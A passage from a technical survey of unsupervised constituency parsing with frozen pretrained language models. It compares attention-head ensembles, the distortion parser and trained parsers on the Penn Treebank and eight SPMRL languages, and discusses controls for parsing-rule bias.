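2. Rank the heads by S-F1 and keep the best K, usually 20.
3. For a new sentence, build one tree with each of these heads.
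4. Convert each tree into a list of syntactic distances, average the lists and turn the result back into a tree.

Averaging across heads keeps a boundary high in the tree when most heads place it there, and it partly cancels out the errors of individual heads.

*Revisiting the Practical Effectiveness of Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models* (Kim, 2022) added two ways of choosing the heads. The greedy method goes through the heads from best to worst and keeps each one only if it raises the ensemble's score on the development set. The beam method works similarly but keeps several candidate groups at each step, so one early choice does not determine the rest. The table compares these methods on the Penn Treebank, with the distortion parser in the last column.

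| Model | Best head | One layer's heads | Top-K | Greedy | Beam | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 34.1 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 43.0 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| BERT-large | 38.7 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 40.9 | 39.2 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 46.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 39.5 | 38.9 | 44.9 | 47.2 | 43.7 | 48.8 |

Combining heads from one layer raises BERT-base's score by only 1.2 points, and in the RoBERTa models it does worse than the best single head. Combining heads from different layers raises BERT-base's score by more than 8 points. Attention that reflects phrases is therefore spread over several layers. In XLM-R, a 12-layer multilingual model, Kim, Li and Lee found the best 20 heads for each of nine languages in layers 6 to 12.

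The distortion parser, using a single layer, still outscores each of these ensembles by 1.3 to 6 points when both use the same model. This may be partly because a hidden representation already combines the output of many heads. Li and Lu did not try averaging the normalized scores from several layers, so it is unknown whether distortion would also gain from an ensemble.

Combining different models helps much more. Kim combined 16, including masked models, left-to-right models and four multilingual ones, and reached 50.4 with top-K, 55.3 with the greedy method and 55.7 with the beam method. The beam score is 6.7 points above the best distortion score. No single model in the experiment scored above 48.5, so different models must make partly different mistakes.

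The beam ensemble took 27 minutes to parse the test data, and it needs gold trees to choose its heads. With only 17 gold trees for choosing them, the score fell to 51.3. To save time, Kim trained an ordinary parser on the ensemble's trees. That parser took 32 seconds and scored 59.3, higher than the trees it learned from, but this approach requires training.

In other languages, the advantage of combining models is small. A greedy ensemble of four multilingual models averaged 46.9 on the eight SPMRL languages, while the distortion parser averaged 45.8 using multilingual BERT alone.

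### Choosing without gold trees in the target language

Most languages have no treebank, so researchers cannot use parsing accuracy to choose a layer or a set of heads for them. In *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2020) tried to identify useful heads from raw sentences alone. They started from the span score of Kim, Li and Lee, which is low when the words in a span have similar attention distributions. If a head's attention reflects phrases, some tree built from it should have a low total score.

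By itself, this criterion picks the wrong heads. If a head gives every word the same attention distribution, all the distances are zero and the head gets a perfect score, although its attention contains no information about phrases. Li, Kim and colleagues therefore subtracted the distance between the two parts of each split, so that a good tree needs parts that are similar inside and different from each other. This favoured the opposite kind of useless head, in which every word attends only to itself or to its neighbour. Their final version also multiplies the cost of each span by its share of the sentence's length:

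s(i, j) = ((j − i + 1) / n) · ( c(i, j) + min over k of [ s(i, k) + s(k + 1, j) − x(i, k, j) ] )

c(i, j) measures how much the words in the span differ from one another, and x(i, k, j) measures how much the two parts differ. The weighting reduces the influence of short spans, where differences between the parts have the strongest effect. The program also uses the ranking to set the number of heads, keeping those before the point where the scores worsen most sharply.

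These are average S-F1 scores on the Penn Treebank for six models, the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet:

| How the heads are chosen | Gold trees needed | S-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best 20 heads on the development set | yes | 44.7 |
| Best head or layer on the development set | yes | 39.8 |
| Corrected ranking | no | 39.8 |
| All heads, without selection | no | 38.0 |
| 30 heads ranked by the original span score | no | 31.6 |

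The corrected ranking matches the best single head or layer chosen with gold trees but is only 1.8 points better than using every head. Most of the benefit comes from averaging many trees rather than from the ranking.

A similar criterion could in principle choose a layer for the distortion parser by picking the one whose best trees have the lowest total score. It would need its own correction, because normalized scores have a lower total when the distortions at a given length are uneven for any reason. A layer with a few extreme values could therefore be chosen without containing more information about phrases.

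Another option is to make the choice in English and apply it to other languages. Kim, Li and Lee selected heads in multilingual models using English gold trees and then parsed eight other languages with the same heads. The results for XLM-R with the characteristic score were:

| Language | Heads chosen in that language | Heads chosen in English |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 45.1 | 43.7 |
| French | 45.5 | 46.2 |
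| German | 41.6 | 41.5 |
| Hebrew | 45.3 | 46.3 |
| Hungarian | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| Korean | 54.3 | 48.9 |
| Polish | 44.6 | 44.8 |
| Swedish | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Average | 45.2 | 44.3 |

Korean accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the averages are 43.9 and 43.7. French, Hebrew and Polish do slightly better with heads chosen in English. Kim, Li and Lee note that languages with small development sets tended to benefit from this, which suggests that a few hundred sentences are not always enough to identify the best heads. They also found that most of the useful heads in XLM-R worked for several languages, and a few for all nine.

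Li, Kim and colleagues combined the two approaches. They ranked heads on raw English sentences and used that ranking for every language, so they needed no gold trees. With XLM-R, their average over nine languages was 37.6, about the same as for the best head or layer chosen with gold trees in each language (37.4) but below the corresponding top-K ensemble (41.8). These scores are not comparable with those in the table above because the two studies evaluated the trees differently. For example, right-branching trees for French score 26.4 in one study and 1.3 in the other.

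The problem is much smaller for the distortion parser. Its best layer in multilingual BERT was 10 or 11 in all eight languages, so a researcher who chose the layer using any one language would be at most one layer off in the others. This makes distortion easier to apply to a language without a treebank than a method that requires choosing among 144 heads.

### Why distortion does not carry over to left-to-right models

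Li and Lu tested only masked models and list this as a limitation. Most large language models now work from left to right, and the distortion parser does not transfer directly to them. Models such as GPT-2 have no mask marker, but a pronoun or another filler word could take its place. A more serious problem is that changing a word in a left-to-right model cannot affect the vectors of the words before it.

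This undermines substitution. Replacing "film this afternoon" in "they watched a film this afternoon" leaves the vectors for "they", "watched" and "a" unchanged, so the distortion is zero even though the span is not a constituent. Every other span that runs to the end of the sentence also has zero distortion. A right-branching tree consists entirely of such spans, so its total is zero, while any other tree contains at least one span that is followed by other words. Substitution alone would therefore produce a right-branching tree for every sentence. In English it would score about 40 without any information about phrases, well above the 25 to 31 it scores with masked models.

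Decontextualization has the opposite flaw. It measures changes in the span itself, and a span at the beginning of the sentence has nothing before it to change. Every span that starts with the first word, such as "They watched a", would therefore have a distortion of zero, and the tree would always be left-branching. Movement is only partly affected, because moving a span to the end leaves the vectors of the words before it unchanged but usually alters those of the other words. Averaging the three perturbations would mix these position effects with any real evidence about phrases.

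Skipping the comparisons that can never show a change would mean that substitution gives no score for spans at the end of the sentence and decontextualization gives none for spans at the beginning. A left-to-right version would need new perturbations or a different way of comparing spans.

Attention-based methods can run on these models, but the restriction affects them too. The first word can attend only to itself, the second to two words, and so on. If every word spread its attention evenly over the words it can attend to, the Hellinger distances between neighbouring words' attention distributions in a six-word sentence would be 0.54, 0.43, 0.37, 0.32 and 0.30. Because these distances fall from left to right, some of the right-branching preference that Kim and colleagues had to add for BERT can arise automatically in GPT-2.

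GPT-2's trees are not simply right-branching. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the small version scored 37.1 and the medium version 39.4, both higher than BERT or RoBERTa with the same method. The small version's trees contained 27% of verb phrases and 55% of prepositional phrases, while right-branching trees contained 71% and 42%. Kim's greedy ensemble scored 45.8 with CTRL, another left-to-right model, which is higher than it scored with either version of BERT. Left-to-right models therefore contain information about phrases that can be extracted without training.

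Choosing the heads is harder in these models. When Li, Kim and colleagues ranked heads without gold trees, the small GPT-2 scored 27.2 and the medium version 29.1. When they chose heads on the development set, the scores were 38.5 and 39.8. They attribute the poor results to the restriction on attention, which they say makes their ranking unreliable.

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have applied distortion parsing to a left-to-right model or to a newer masked model. Chen discusses Li and Lu's parser as one of several that score spans with a language model, but uses a different method. Other recent work on phrases in language models relies on training or on the models' outputs. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) trains probes on GPT-2's vectors to identify phrase types. *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* (2026)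 trains a model to output a sentence's tree as a sequence of symbols.

The closest alternative for a left-to-right model is the method in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, which reconstructs trees from ChatGPT's behaviour. The researchers repeated their word-deletion task on the same sentence with many different demonstrations and collected the strings that ChatGPT deleted. For each possible tree, they calculated the share of those strings that matched one of its phrases, and chose the tree with the highest share. Because the method doesn't use hidden representations, it also works with models whose weights are not public and requires no choice of layer, but the resulting tree provides no evidence about where the model stores constituency information.

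## How accurate the trees are, by phrase type and by language

The distortion parser runs on the test sentences using the layer chosen on the development set. The table compares its S-F1 on the Penn Treebank with that of the word-pair methods and the ensembles of attention heads, all using the same four frozen models. Li and Lu collected the figures.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
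|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching trees | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Syntactic distance | 32.4 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| Syntactic distance with right-branching preference | 42.3 | 44.4 | 42.1 | 42.3 |
| MART | 42.1 | 42.9 | 42.2 | 41.3 |
| Attention span scores, top-K ensemble | 42.7 | 44.6 | 45.0 | 42.8 |
| Attention span scores, greedy ensemble | 43.0 | 45.0 | 45.4 | 47.2 |
| Distortion | 49.0 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 48.8 |

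Distortion gives the best trees with every model. A larger model does not reliably improve them. Moving from base to large raises the score by 2.1 points for RoBERTa but lowers it by 0.8 for BERT.

The best possible binary trees score 84.3, so with BERT-base the parser covers about a fifth of the distance between right-branching trees and that limit. Shayegh and colleagues ran the parser five times with BERT-base and got an average of 47.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. A frozen model with the same settings always produces the same trees, so the runs presumably differed in some setting. The published score of 49.0 is slightly above their average, but 47.8 is still well above the other methods' scores with BERT-base.

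### Which phrases the parser finds

The next table shows the percentage of gold phrases of each type that appear in the trees. The first four rows cover right-branching trees and three methods that use BERT-base. The last two rows cover stronger parsers for comparison, a compound PCFG (a grammar trained on raw text) and Kim's greedy ensemble of 16 frozen models.

| Method | S-F1 | Noun phrase | Prepositional phrase | Adverb phrase | Adjective phrase | Subordinate clause | Verb phrase |
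|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching trees | 39.8 | 25 | 42 | 38 | 28 | 69 | 72 |
| Syntactic distance with preference | 42.3 | 46 | 43 | 65 | 41 | 45 | 49 |
| MART | 42.1 | 45 | 51 | 57 | 48 | 52 | 47 |
| Distortion | 49.0 | 65 | 74 | 64 | 46 | 49 | 39 |
| Compound PCFG | 55.2 | 75 | 69 | 53 | 40 | 56 | 42 |
| Ensemble of 16 models | 55.3 | 75 | 76 | 76 | 50 | 54 | 36 |

The distortion parser's advantage comes mainly from noun phrases and prepositional phrases. Its recall is 20 percentage points higher than MART's for noun phrases and 23 points higher for prepositional phrases, but 8 points lower for verb phrases and 3 points lower for subordinate clauses. The other three models show the same pattern, with recall of 58% to 62% for noun phrases and 41% to 43% for verb phrases.

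Like the distortion parser, the compound PCFG and the ensemble have low recall for verb phrases, finding only 42% and 36% of them, although both score much higher overall. The two methods that find more, syntactic distance with the added preference and MART, both favour right-branching trees, which contain most verb phrases automatically. The distortion parser does not share this preference, and its tendency toward balanced trees may lower its recall further.

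These figures describe a tree with good small phrases but a wrong spine, meaning the chain of long phrases that holds the sentence together. Take the invented sentence "the committee will discuss the cost of the project on Monday". In the style of the Penn Treebank, its tree is

((the committee) (will (discuss ((the cost) (of (the project))) (on Monday))))

A parser that recognizes the small phrases but not the verb phrases might produce

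((((the committee) (will discuss)) ((the cost) (of (the project)))) (on Monday))

The gold tree has eight non-trivial phrases, and the two simple alternatives find different ones:

| Tree | Noun phrases (of 4) | Prepositional phrases (of 2) | Verb phrases (of 2) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good small phrases, wrong spine | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Right-branching | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 |

The first tree scores twice as high, and a program could use it to pick out "the cost of the project". But it makes "the committee will discuss" a phrase and has no phrase for what the committee will do. It also attaches "on Monday" to the rest of the sentence rather than putting it in the verb phrase. The right-branching tree has both verb phrases but none of the noun phrases. On real sentences, the distortion parser also misses about a third of noun phrases.

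### Eight other languages

The table combines Li and Lu's results for the eight SPMRL languages with branching baselines and the score of the best possible binary trees, both from *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*. Li and Lu gave no branching baselines for these languages. The fixed rule is left-branching or right-branching, whichever scores higher. The attention ensemble is Kim, Li and Lee's, and both it and the distortion parser use multilingual BERT.

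| Language | Fixed branching rule | Compound PCFG | Attention ensemble | Distortion | Best possible binary trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 17.9 | 27.9 | 41.6 | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| French | 26.4 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 | 72.1 |
| German | 14.7 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 40.8 | 56.7 |
| Hebrew | 30.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 50.4 | 81.1 |
| Hungarian | 13.3 | 38.3 | 40.4 | 39.1 | 58.7 |
| Korean | 19.2 | 27.7 | 49.8 | 43.7 | 91.1 |
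| Polish | 34.2 | 32.4 | 42.9 | 53.3 | 63.8 |
| Swedish | 30.4 | 23.7 | 39.3 | 46.3 | 64.4 |
| Average | 23.3 | 33.4 | 42.7 | 45.8 | 68.9 |

Distortion beats the attention ensemble in six languages, though by only half a point in German. It is 1.3 points behind in Hungarian and 6.1 behind in Korean.

The distortion parser's lead over the fixed rule ranges from 16 points in Swedish to 26 in Basque, German and Hungarian, compared with 9 in English. A right-branching rule fits English phrases unusually well, so it is hardest to beat in English. The results in other languages are therefore better evidence that the scores depend on the words.

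The languages also rank differently when their scores are measured against the limits in the last column. German has one of the lowest scores, but its gold trees contain so many phrases with more than two parts that no binary parser could exceed 56.7. The parser reaches the largest share of the possible score in Polish (84%) and the smallest in Korean (48%).

These percentages are approximate because research groups prepare the treebanks differently. Kim reran the top-K ensemble on multilingual BERT and got 35.9 for French and 51.1 for Polish, whereas Kim, Li and Lee had reported 45.6 and 42.9. The method and model were essentially the same, so treebank preparation or scoring probably explains most of the difference. A lead of a few points in one language therefore means little when the two scores come from different papers. The much larger leads over fixed branching are more reliable, and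 so is the average over eight languages.

### Removing one perturbation in each language

Li and Lu also left out one perturbation at a time in each language, using the development sentences:

| Language | All three | Without substitution | Without decontextualization | Without movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 42.5 | 42.3 | 42.6 | 31.8 |
| French | 47.7 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| German | 43.9 | 42.2 | 41.0 | 45.7 |
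| Hebrew | 51.4 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 42.8 |
| Hungarian | 33.2 | 31.6 | 31.3 | 29.5 |
| Korean | 43.2 | 41.5 | 40.9 | 41.2 |
| Polish | 55.2 | 55.3 | 51.8 | 47.4 |
| Swedish | 40.5 | 39.6 | 38.3 | 36.2 |
| Average | 44.7 | 43.7 | 42.4 | 39.6 |

Some of these scores differ considerably from the test scores. Hungarian scores 33.2 on the development sentences, which average 25 words, and 39.1 on the test sentences, which average 17. In all four languages where the average lengths differ by at least two words (Basque, German, Hungarian and Swedish), the set with shorter sentences scores higher. Accuracy in these languages may therefore depend more on sentence length than in English, where Shayegh and colleagues found little effect.

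Movement is the most useful perturbation on average, as it is for most of the English models. Leaving it out lowers the score by 5.1 points, compared with 2.3 for decontextualization and 1.0 for substitution. The drop varies widely by language, from 10.7 points in Basque to 2.0 in Korean, and in German the parser scores 1.8 points higher without movement.

Evidence from treebanks also counts against Li and Lu's explanation for German, that its word order is stricter than English word order. *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing* reports that German treebanks have more discontinuous phrases, which are interrupted by words from elsewhere in the sentence. One of these treebanks, NEGRA, uses an annotation scheme designed for languages with free word order.

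Li and Lu also assume that movement works better in languages with more flexible word order, but this fits only some of the languages. Basque and Polish have flexible word order, and movement adds 10.7 and 7.8 points there. Hungarian and Korean also have fairly flexible word order, yet movement adds only 3.7 and 2.0 points, less than the 5.9 it adds in French, where the order is more fixed.

The rule that the verb comes second in a German main clause is a better candidate. It may contribute to the problem, but it cannot be a sufficient explanation, because Swedish has the same rule and its score falls by 4.3 points without movement. The flatness of the German gold trees cannot be a sufficient explanation either, since the Hungarian limit is almost as low and movement still helps in Hungarian.

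Movement may also provide useful evidence in German but be weighted too heavily, as the five-point gain from weighting the perturbations equally suggests. Li and Lu did not report results for the equally weighted version both with and without movement on the same German sentences, which would show whether movement itself is harmful or only its weight.

### Parsers that learn from raw text

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a set of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases, where each rule has a probability. A program can learn a PCFG from raw text by adjusting these probabilities to make the training sentences as likely as possible. A sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its possible trees. In a compound PCFG, the rule probabilities can also vary from sentence to sentence.

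In 2023 the distortion parser was about level with the weaker trained parsers. Two language models with a built-in bias toward tree structure scored 47.3 and 48.1, an ordinary neural PCFG 50.8 and the compound PCFG 55.2. Cao and colleagues' parser, at 62.8 after refinement, was already far ahead. Since then the best scores have risen to about 70:

| Parser | Year | What it learns from | S-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
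| Distortion with BERT-base | 2023 | nothing beyond the frozen model | 49.0 |
| Compound PCFG | 2019 | raw sentences | 55.2 |
| Constituency tests with refinement | 2020 | raw sentences, using RoBERTa | 62.8 |
| Ensemble of seven unsupervised parsers | 2023 | its members' trees | 70.4 |
| PCFG guided by other parsers | 2025 | raw sentences and trees from three unsupervised parsers | 70.2 |
| Holographic Neural PCFG | 2026 | raw sentences and paraphrases | 68.1 |

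All these scores use the same test section and measure, unlabelled S-F1 without punctuation. The three newest are averages over four or five runs.

Shayegh and colleagues' ensemble counts how many of its seven parsers propose each span of a sentence, then finds the binary tree whose spans have the highest total count. This works because the parsers make different mistakes. Three parsers that each scored 59 to 61 against the gold trees scored only 56 to 64 against one another, while repeated runs of one parser scored about 74 against each other. The distortion parser is one of the seven, but the overall score does not measure its individual contribution.

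Park and Kim (2025), in *Probability Distribution Collapse*, found that many phrase categories in a neural PCFG end up with almost the same rule probabilities, so those categories are wasted. They redesigned how the network computes these probabilities and guided the grammar with trees from other parsers. It scored 70.2 with only 90 categories, slightly more than an earlier grammar guided in the same way scored with 4,500. The result depends on those trees, since a 30-category version without them scored 46.2, less than the distortion parser.

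*Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* uses paraphrases written by a large language model and treats word sequences that recur across them as likely phrases. This raised its score from 64.6 to 68.1. Kemal and Lieck (2026), in *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction*, tested their parser on sentences of at most eight tokens from an artificial grammar rather than a treebank, so it has no comparable score.

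The 21-point gap found in English does not appear in the eight SPMRL languages, where Park and Kim's grammar averages 45.3 and distortion averages 45.8. The treebank preparation may differ, so the half-point difference is not meaningful. Results vary by language: the grammar is ahead by 7.9 points in German and 5.0 in Hungarian, while distortion is ahead by 7.6 in Polish and 11.9 in Swedish. One likely reason the English gap disappears is that a grammar has to learn each language from the sentences in a single treebank, whereas multilingual BERT was trained on far more text.

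### Parsers that learn from gold trees

Supervised parsers remain far more accurate. In *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing*, the best new parser scores 96.2 on the Penn Treebank test set, and the best earlier one 96.4. These parsers learn from about 40,000 gold trees.

The supervised parsers' scores are not directly comparable with S-F1. The parsers must also label each phrase correctly, which makes the test harder. But their trees don't have to be binary, so they can reach 100, and the standard scoring program counts the phrase covering the whole sentence, which is easy to get right. Their scores are also computed over the whole corpus rather than averaged over sentences. These differences could not account for a gap of 47 points.

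Scores in other languages are lower but still high. The best parser in the same comparison scores 90.5 on TIGER, a German treebank, where it also has to find discontinuous phrases. For Korean, *Representing and Parsing Korean Constituency Structure at Different Levels of Granularity* (2026) reports labelled scores of up to about 85, on a different treebank from the one Li and Lu used. Parsers can therefore learn Korean phrase structure from examples, even though distortion recovers less than half of what a binary tree could contain.

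The lack of gold trees explains only part of the gap between unsupervised and supervised parsers. When Shayegh and colleagues trained a parser on the best possible binary trees, it scored only 76.0. The same type of parser scored 71.7 when trained on their ensemble's trees, so better training trees would help little unless the parser's design also changed.

### What the trees are useful for

Extracted trees could be most useful in a language with few or no gold trees. Kim simulated this in English by giving the ensemble of 16 frozen models and an ordinary supervised parser the same small number of gold trees. The ensemble used them to choose its attention heads, and the parser trained on them.

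| Gold trees (approximate) | Greedy ensemble | Supervised parser |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| 17 | 49.4 | 17.0 |
| 34 | 49.9 | 31.1 |
| 85 | 52.7 | 50.2 |
| 170 | 54.3 | 71.4 |
| 1,700 | 55.3 | 92.2 |

The supervised parser overtakes the ensemble when trained on between 85 and 170 trees. With 85 trees, it scores higher than the distortion parser with any of the four models. A linguist can draw a hundred trees in a reasonable time, so for most purposes annotating a small sample would be more useful than improving the extraction method. The ensemble also used 12 English models, and few other languages have that many.

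Kim also used extracted trees to train recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's words together with its tree, and then trained these models further on raw text. Models that started from the greedy ensemble's trees reached a perplexity of 81.3, compared with 85.4 for those that started from a compound PCFG's trees. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Starting from the beam ensemble's trees gave a perplexity of 82.0 and raised the parsing score from 55.7 to 60.7.

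Li and Lu expected a similar procedure to improve their own results. Shayegh and colleagues tried it with the distortion parser's trees, and the score rose only from 48.8 to 50.8. The same training raised a compound PCFG from 60.1 to 67.4. These are single runs, but they suggest distortion trees are a weaker starting point. A model learning from them may have trouble correcting systematic mistakes, such as the missing verb phrases.

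Kim also supplied trees to a text classifier that combines the words of a sentence in the order given by its tree. Two of the four tasks were kinds of movie-review sentiment classification, and the others were telling subjective sentences from objective ones and sorting questions by type. On every task, trees from a supervised parser gave the highest accuracy, followed by extracted trees and then right-branching trees. But the differences were marginal, so accuracy on these tasks hardly depends on having the right tree.

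Unsupervised trees may be more useful when the text differs from the treebank. Shayegh and colleagues tested their parsers on SUSANNE, a separate collection of 6,424 English sentences, without training on it. Their ensemble method performed about as well there as a supervised parser trained on gold trees.

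## Checking whether a good score is due to syntax

Trees from a frozen model can match many of a treebank's phrases for reasons that have little to do with syntax. For example, the parsing rule may favour trees shaped like English ones, or the parser may group words because their meanings are related. Researchers have devised checks for most of these problems but have applied few of them to the distortion parser.

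### Parsing rules that favour English trees

The older parser that splits a sentence next to its highest-scoring word shows how much a splitting rule can contribute to a score. Dyer and colleagues applied it to an ordinary LSTM, a network that reads a sentence from left to right, and scored each word by how much stored information the network discarded at that word. The trees scored 47.0 on the Penn Treebank. ON-LSTM, a network designed to imitate phrase structure, scored 47.7 with the same rule, so its design added only 0.7 points.

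The highest-scoring word normally goes into the right-hand part of the split. Dyer and colleagues then put it in the left-hand part, and the score fell to 33.8, although the network and the word scores were the same. With random word scores, the original and changed rules scored 19.9 and 16.8, compared with 18.3 for an unbiased choice of trees. The gap is probably larger with real scores because the changed rule also splits in the wrong place. If the network discards a lot at a word, a phrase has probably just ended, so the split belongs before that word, not after it.

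The original rule can build 13 of the 14 binary trees for a five-word sentence, but only 2,327 of the 4,862 for a ten-word one.

Random input is a simple way to test any parsing rule, because a tree built from random numbers reflects only the rule. Li and colleagues ran this test in three languages. The table gives corpus-level F1:

| Parsing rule, with random input | English | English reversed | Chinese | German |
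|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split at the largest gap (syntactic distance) | 18.3 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| Total attention within spans (Mareček and Rosa) | 21.4 | 21.5 | 17.2 | 17.8 |
| MART | 26.1 | 15.4 | 19.9 | 9.0 |
| Random trees, for comparison | 18.3 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 17.0 |
| Right-branching trees, for comparison | 35.8 | 10.4 | 19.8 | 8.0 |

In Chinese and German, MART with random input scores almost the same as right-branching trees. That score is higher than the score of random trees in Chinese, but only about half of it in German. Wu and colleagues report a loss of 0.9 points without the right-branching bias, which would leave MART at 41.2 on the Penn Treebank, just 1.4 points above right-branching trees.

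Syntactic distance passes the test unless the experimenter adds the right-branching preference. Parsers that learn from raw text can also be biased. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) reports that trees from different parsers overlap less than trees from repeated runs of one parser, which suggests that each design favours certain tree shapes.

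Reversing the word order cannot detect every bias. Mareček and Rosa's rule scores the same in both directions, but about three points above random trees. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule favours balanced trees, which reversal would not reveal because the mirror image of a balanced tree is also balanced. The distortion parser's length normalization may create the same preference. Running the parser on random distortions would measure this preference directly, but Li and Lu do not report this test.

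A hidden preference for right-branching trees would not help the parser in every language. In Korean, right-branching trees score 19.2 in the baselines of Kim, Li and Lee, lower than random trees at 22.2, but the distortion parser scores 43.7.

### What an untrained network can produce

Architecture alone could also create patterns that look like phrases. To test this, Kim and colleagues built trees from XLNet-base with random weights. Trees built from hidden representations scored 19.6 and those built from attention scored 20.1, compared with 18.1 for random trees. They contained about the same share of noun phrases as random trees (26% and 25%, against 23%).

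The comparison slightly favors the pretrained model, because Kim and colleagues used its score from the best setting but averaged the random networks' scores over five sets of weights and every distance formula. A stricter control would use the best setting for each random network too. That change is unlikely to close the gap, since the pretrained XLNet-base scored 40.1.

Wu and colleagues ran a similar control for dependency trees. On short sentences, BERT with random weights got 16.9% of the links right, compared with 58.6% for the trained model and 20.6% for a rule that links every word to its neighbour on one side.

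Architecture matters more in left-to-right models. Li and colleagues gave the gap-splitting rule random attention weights in which each word could attend only to itself and earlier words. The trees scored 20.4 on English and 13.2 on reversed English. When every word could attend to the whole sentence, both scores were about 18. The restriction therefore favours right-branching trees, even with an unbiased parsing rule.

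Li and Lu report no trees from networks with random weights. Alleman and colleagues found that such networks give the same distortion for every kind of swap tested, so trees extracted from them would probably score close to chance. Extracting these trees would still be useful because it could isolate the advantage that movement may give to spans at the edges of a sentence.

### Gold trees used to choose settings

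Researchers often use gold trees to choose the settings of parsers described as unsupervised. Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, asked how well a supervised parser would do if it were trained on those trees instead. They tested four parsers that learn from raw text. Two of them, PRPN and ON-LSTM, are language models with a built-in bias toward tree structure.

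Each parser's settings were first chosen without gold trees, based on how well it predicted or reconstructed text. They were then chosen using 15, 55 or 1,700 gold trees from the development set. For the supervised parser, the same trees were split between training and choosing settings, for instance 10 for training and 5 for settings.

Shi and colleagues also strengthened the supervised parser in two ways. Subtree substitution creates new training sentences by replacing a phrase in one tree with a phrase from another, whether or not the result is grammatical. Self-training uses the parser's own output on raw sentences as training data, and they repeated it five times. The table gives unlabelled F1 on the Penn Treebank test set:

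| Gold trees | PRPN | DIORA | Compound PCFG | ON-LSTM | Supervised parser | Supervised, with substitution | Supervised, with substitution and self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 46.6 | 39.2 | 39.0 | – | – | – |
| 15 | 44.6 | 47.7 | 39.2 | 51.5 | 42.1 | 52.5 | 53.4 |
| 55 | 44.7 | 47.6 | 39.2 | 51.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 61.2 |
| 1,700 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 39.2 | 52.0 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 85.1 |

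(The compound PCFG scores far below its usual 55.2, probably because Shi and colleagues kept all 35,000 words in its vocabulary instead of the most frequent 10,000.)

Using 15 trees raises ON-LSTM's score by 12.5 points, and using 1,700 adds almost nothing more. The plain supervised parser needs 55 trees to beat all four, but only 15 with subtree substitution. Its scores are not strictly comparable with the other parsers' scores, because it can build phrases with more than two parts and so can exceed the binary limit of 84.3.

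In Kim's simulation, a supervised parser scored only 17.0 with about 17 trees. Shi and colleagues' parser probably did better partly because it started with word vectors from a language model trained on the treebank's raw sentences. Researchers should therefore compare an extraction method with a supervised parser that also makes good use of raw text. Shi and colleagues propose that future work either choose settings without gold trees, or use as few as possible and report how well a supervised parser does with the same trees.

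By this standard, the distortion parser is a poor way to use 1,700 gold trees. That does not make its score poor evidence about BERT. The final score comes from separate test sentences, and the gold trees can influence it only through the choices they determine. A binary tree for one 20-word sentence is one of 1.8 billion possibilities, so specifying it takes about 31 bits of information. Choosing a layer conveys far less:

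| What the gold trees choose | Possible choices | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Layer, in a base model (distortion, MART) | 12 | 3.6 bits |
| Layer, in a large model (distortion, MART) | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Layer, head and distance, in a base model (syntactic distance) | 348 | 8.4 bits |
| Any group of heads, in a base model (greedy ensemble) | 2¹⁴⁴ | 144 bits |

The choice of layer therefore cannot carry much information about the trees. A small choice can still matter if one of the options happens to produce English-shaped trees, which becomes more likely as a researcher tries more heads and formulas. Kim's greedy ensemble is the most exposed to this risk because it tests every head against the gold trees, and combining 16 models adds more heads.

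One way to check is to apply the same settings to different text. Kim and colleagues parsed MNLI sentences using the attention head and distance formula that worked best for XLNet-base on the Penn Treebank. The trees scored 39.2, compared with 39.3 for the best settings on MNLI, so that choice at least did not depend on peculiarities of the *Wall Street Journal*.

Li and Lu used gold trees to choose the distortion parser's layer and squared distances. They also based its perturbations on constituency tests, which they describe as stronger prior knowledge than MART uses. The experimenters therefore supply some of the knowledge of what makes a phrase, although the tests are not supervision by gold trees.

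### Sentences without ordinary meaning

The words in "a film" form a phrase and also make sense together, so a good score could reflect syntax or meaning. To separate the two, researchers have tested models on sentences that keep the original grammar but no longer make sense. Both main studies used trained probes.

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, made nonsensical sentences by replacing single words in the Penn Treebank, although they write in the abstract that they replaced constituents. Each substitute had appeared in the same grammatical context as the original word, with the same part of speech, the same grammatical relation to the word it depends on, and the same relations to the words that depend on it. For example, "join the board as a nonexecutive director" became "succeed either board as a cash-rich director".

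To rebuild the trees, they trained linear classifiers on the vectors of adjacent words and retrained them on each version of the text. As a control, they used a version of BERT that kept its trained input vectors but had random weights everywhere else. The table gives labelled F1, which also requires the right phrase type:

| Training / test sentences | RoBERTa | BERT | BERT with random weights |
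|---|---|---|---|
| Normal / normal | 82.6 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| One third replaced / one third replaced | 77.8 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
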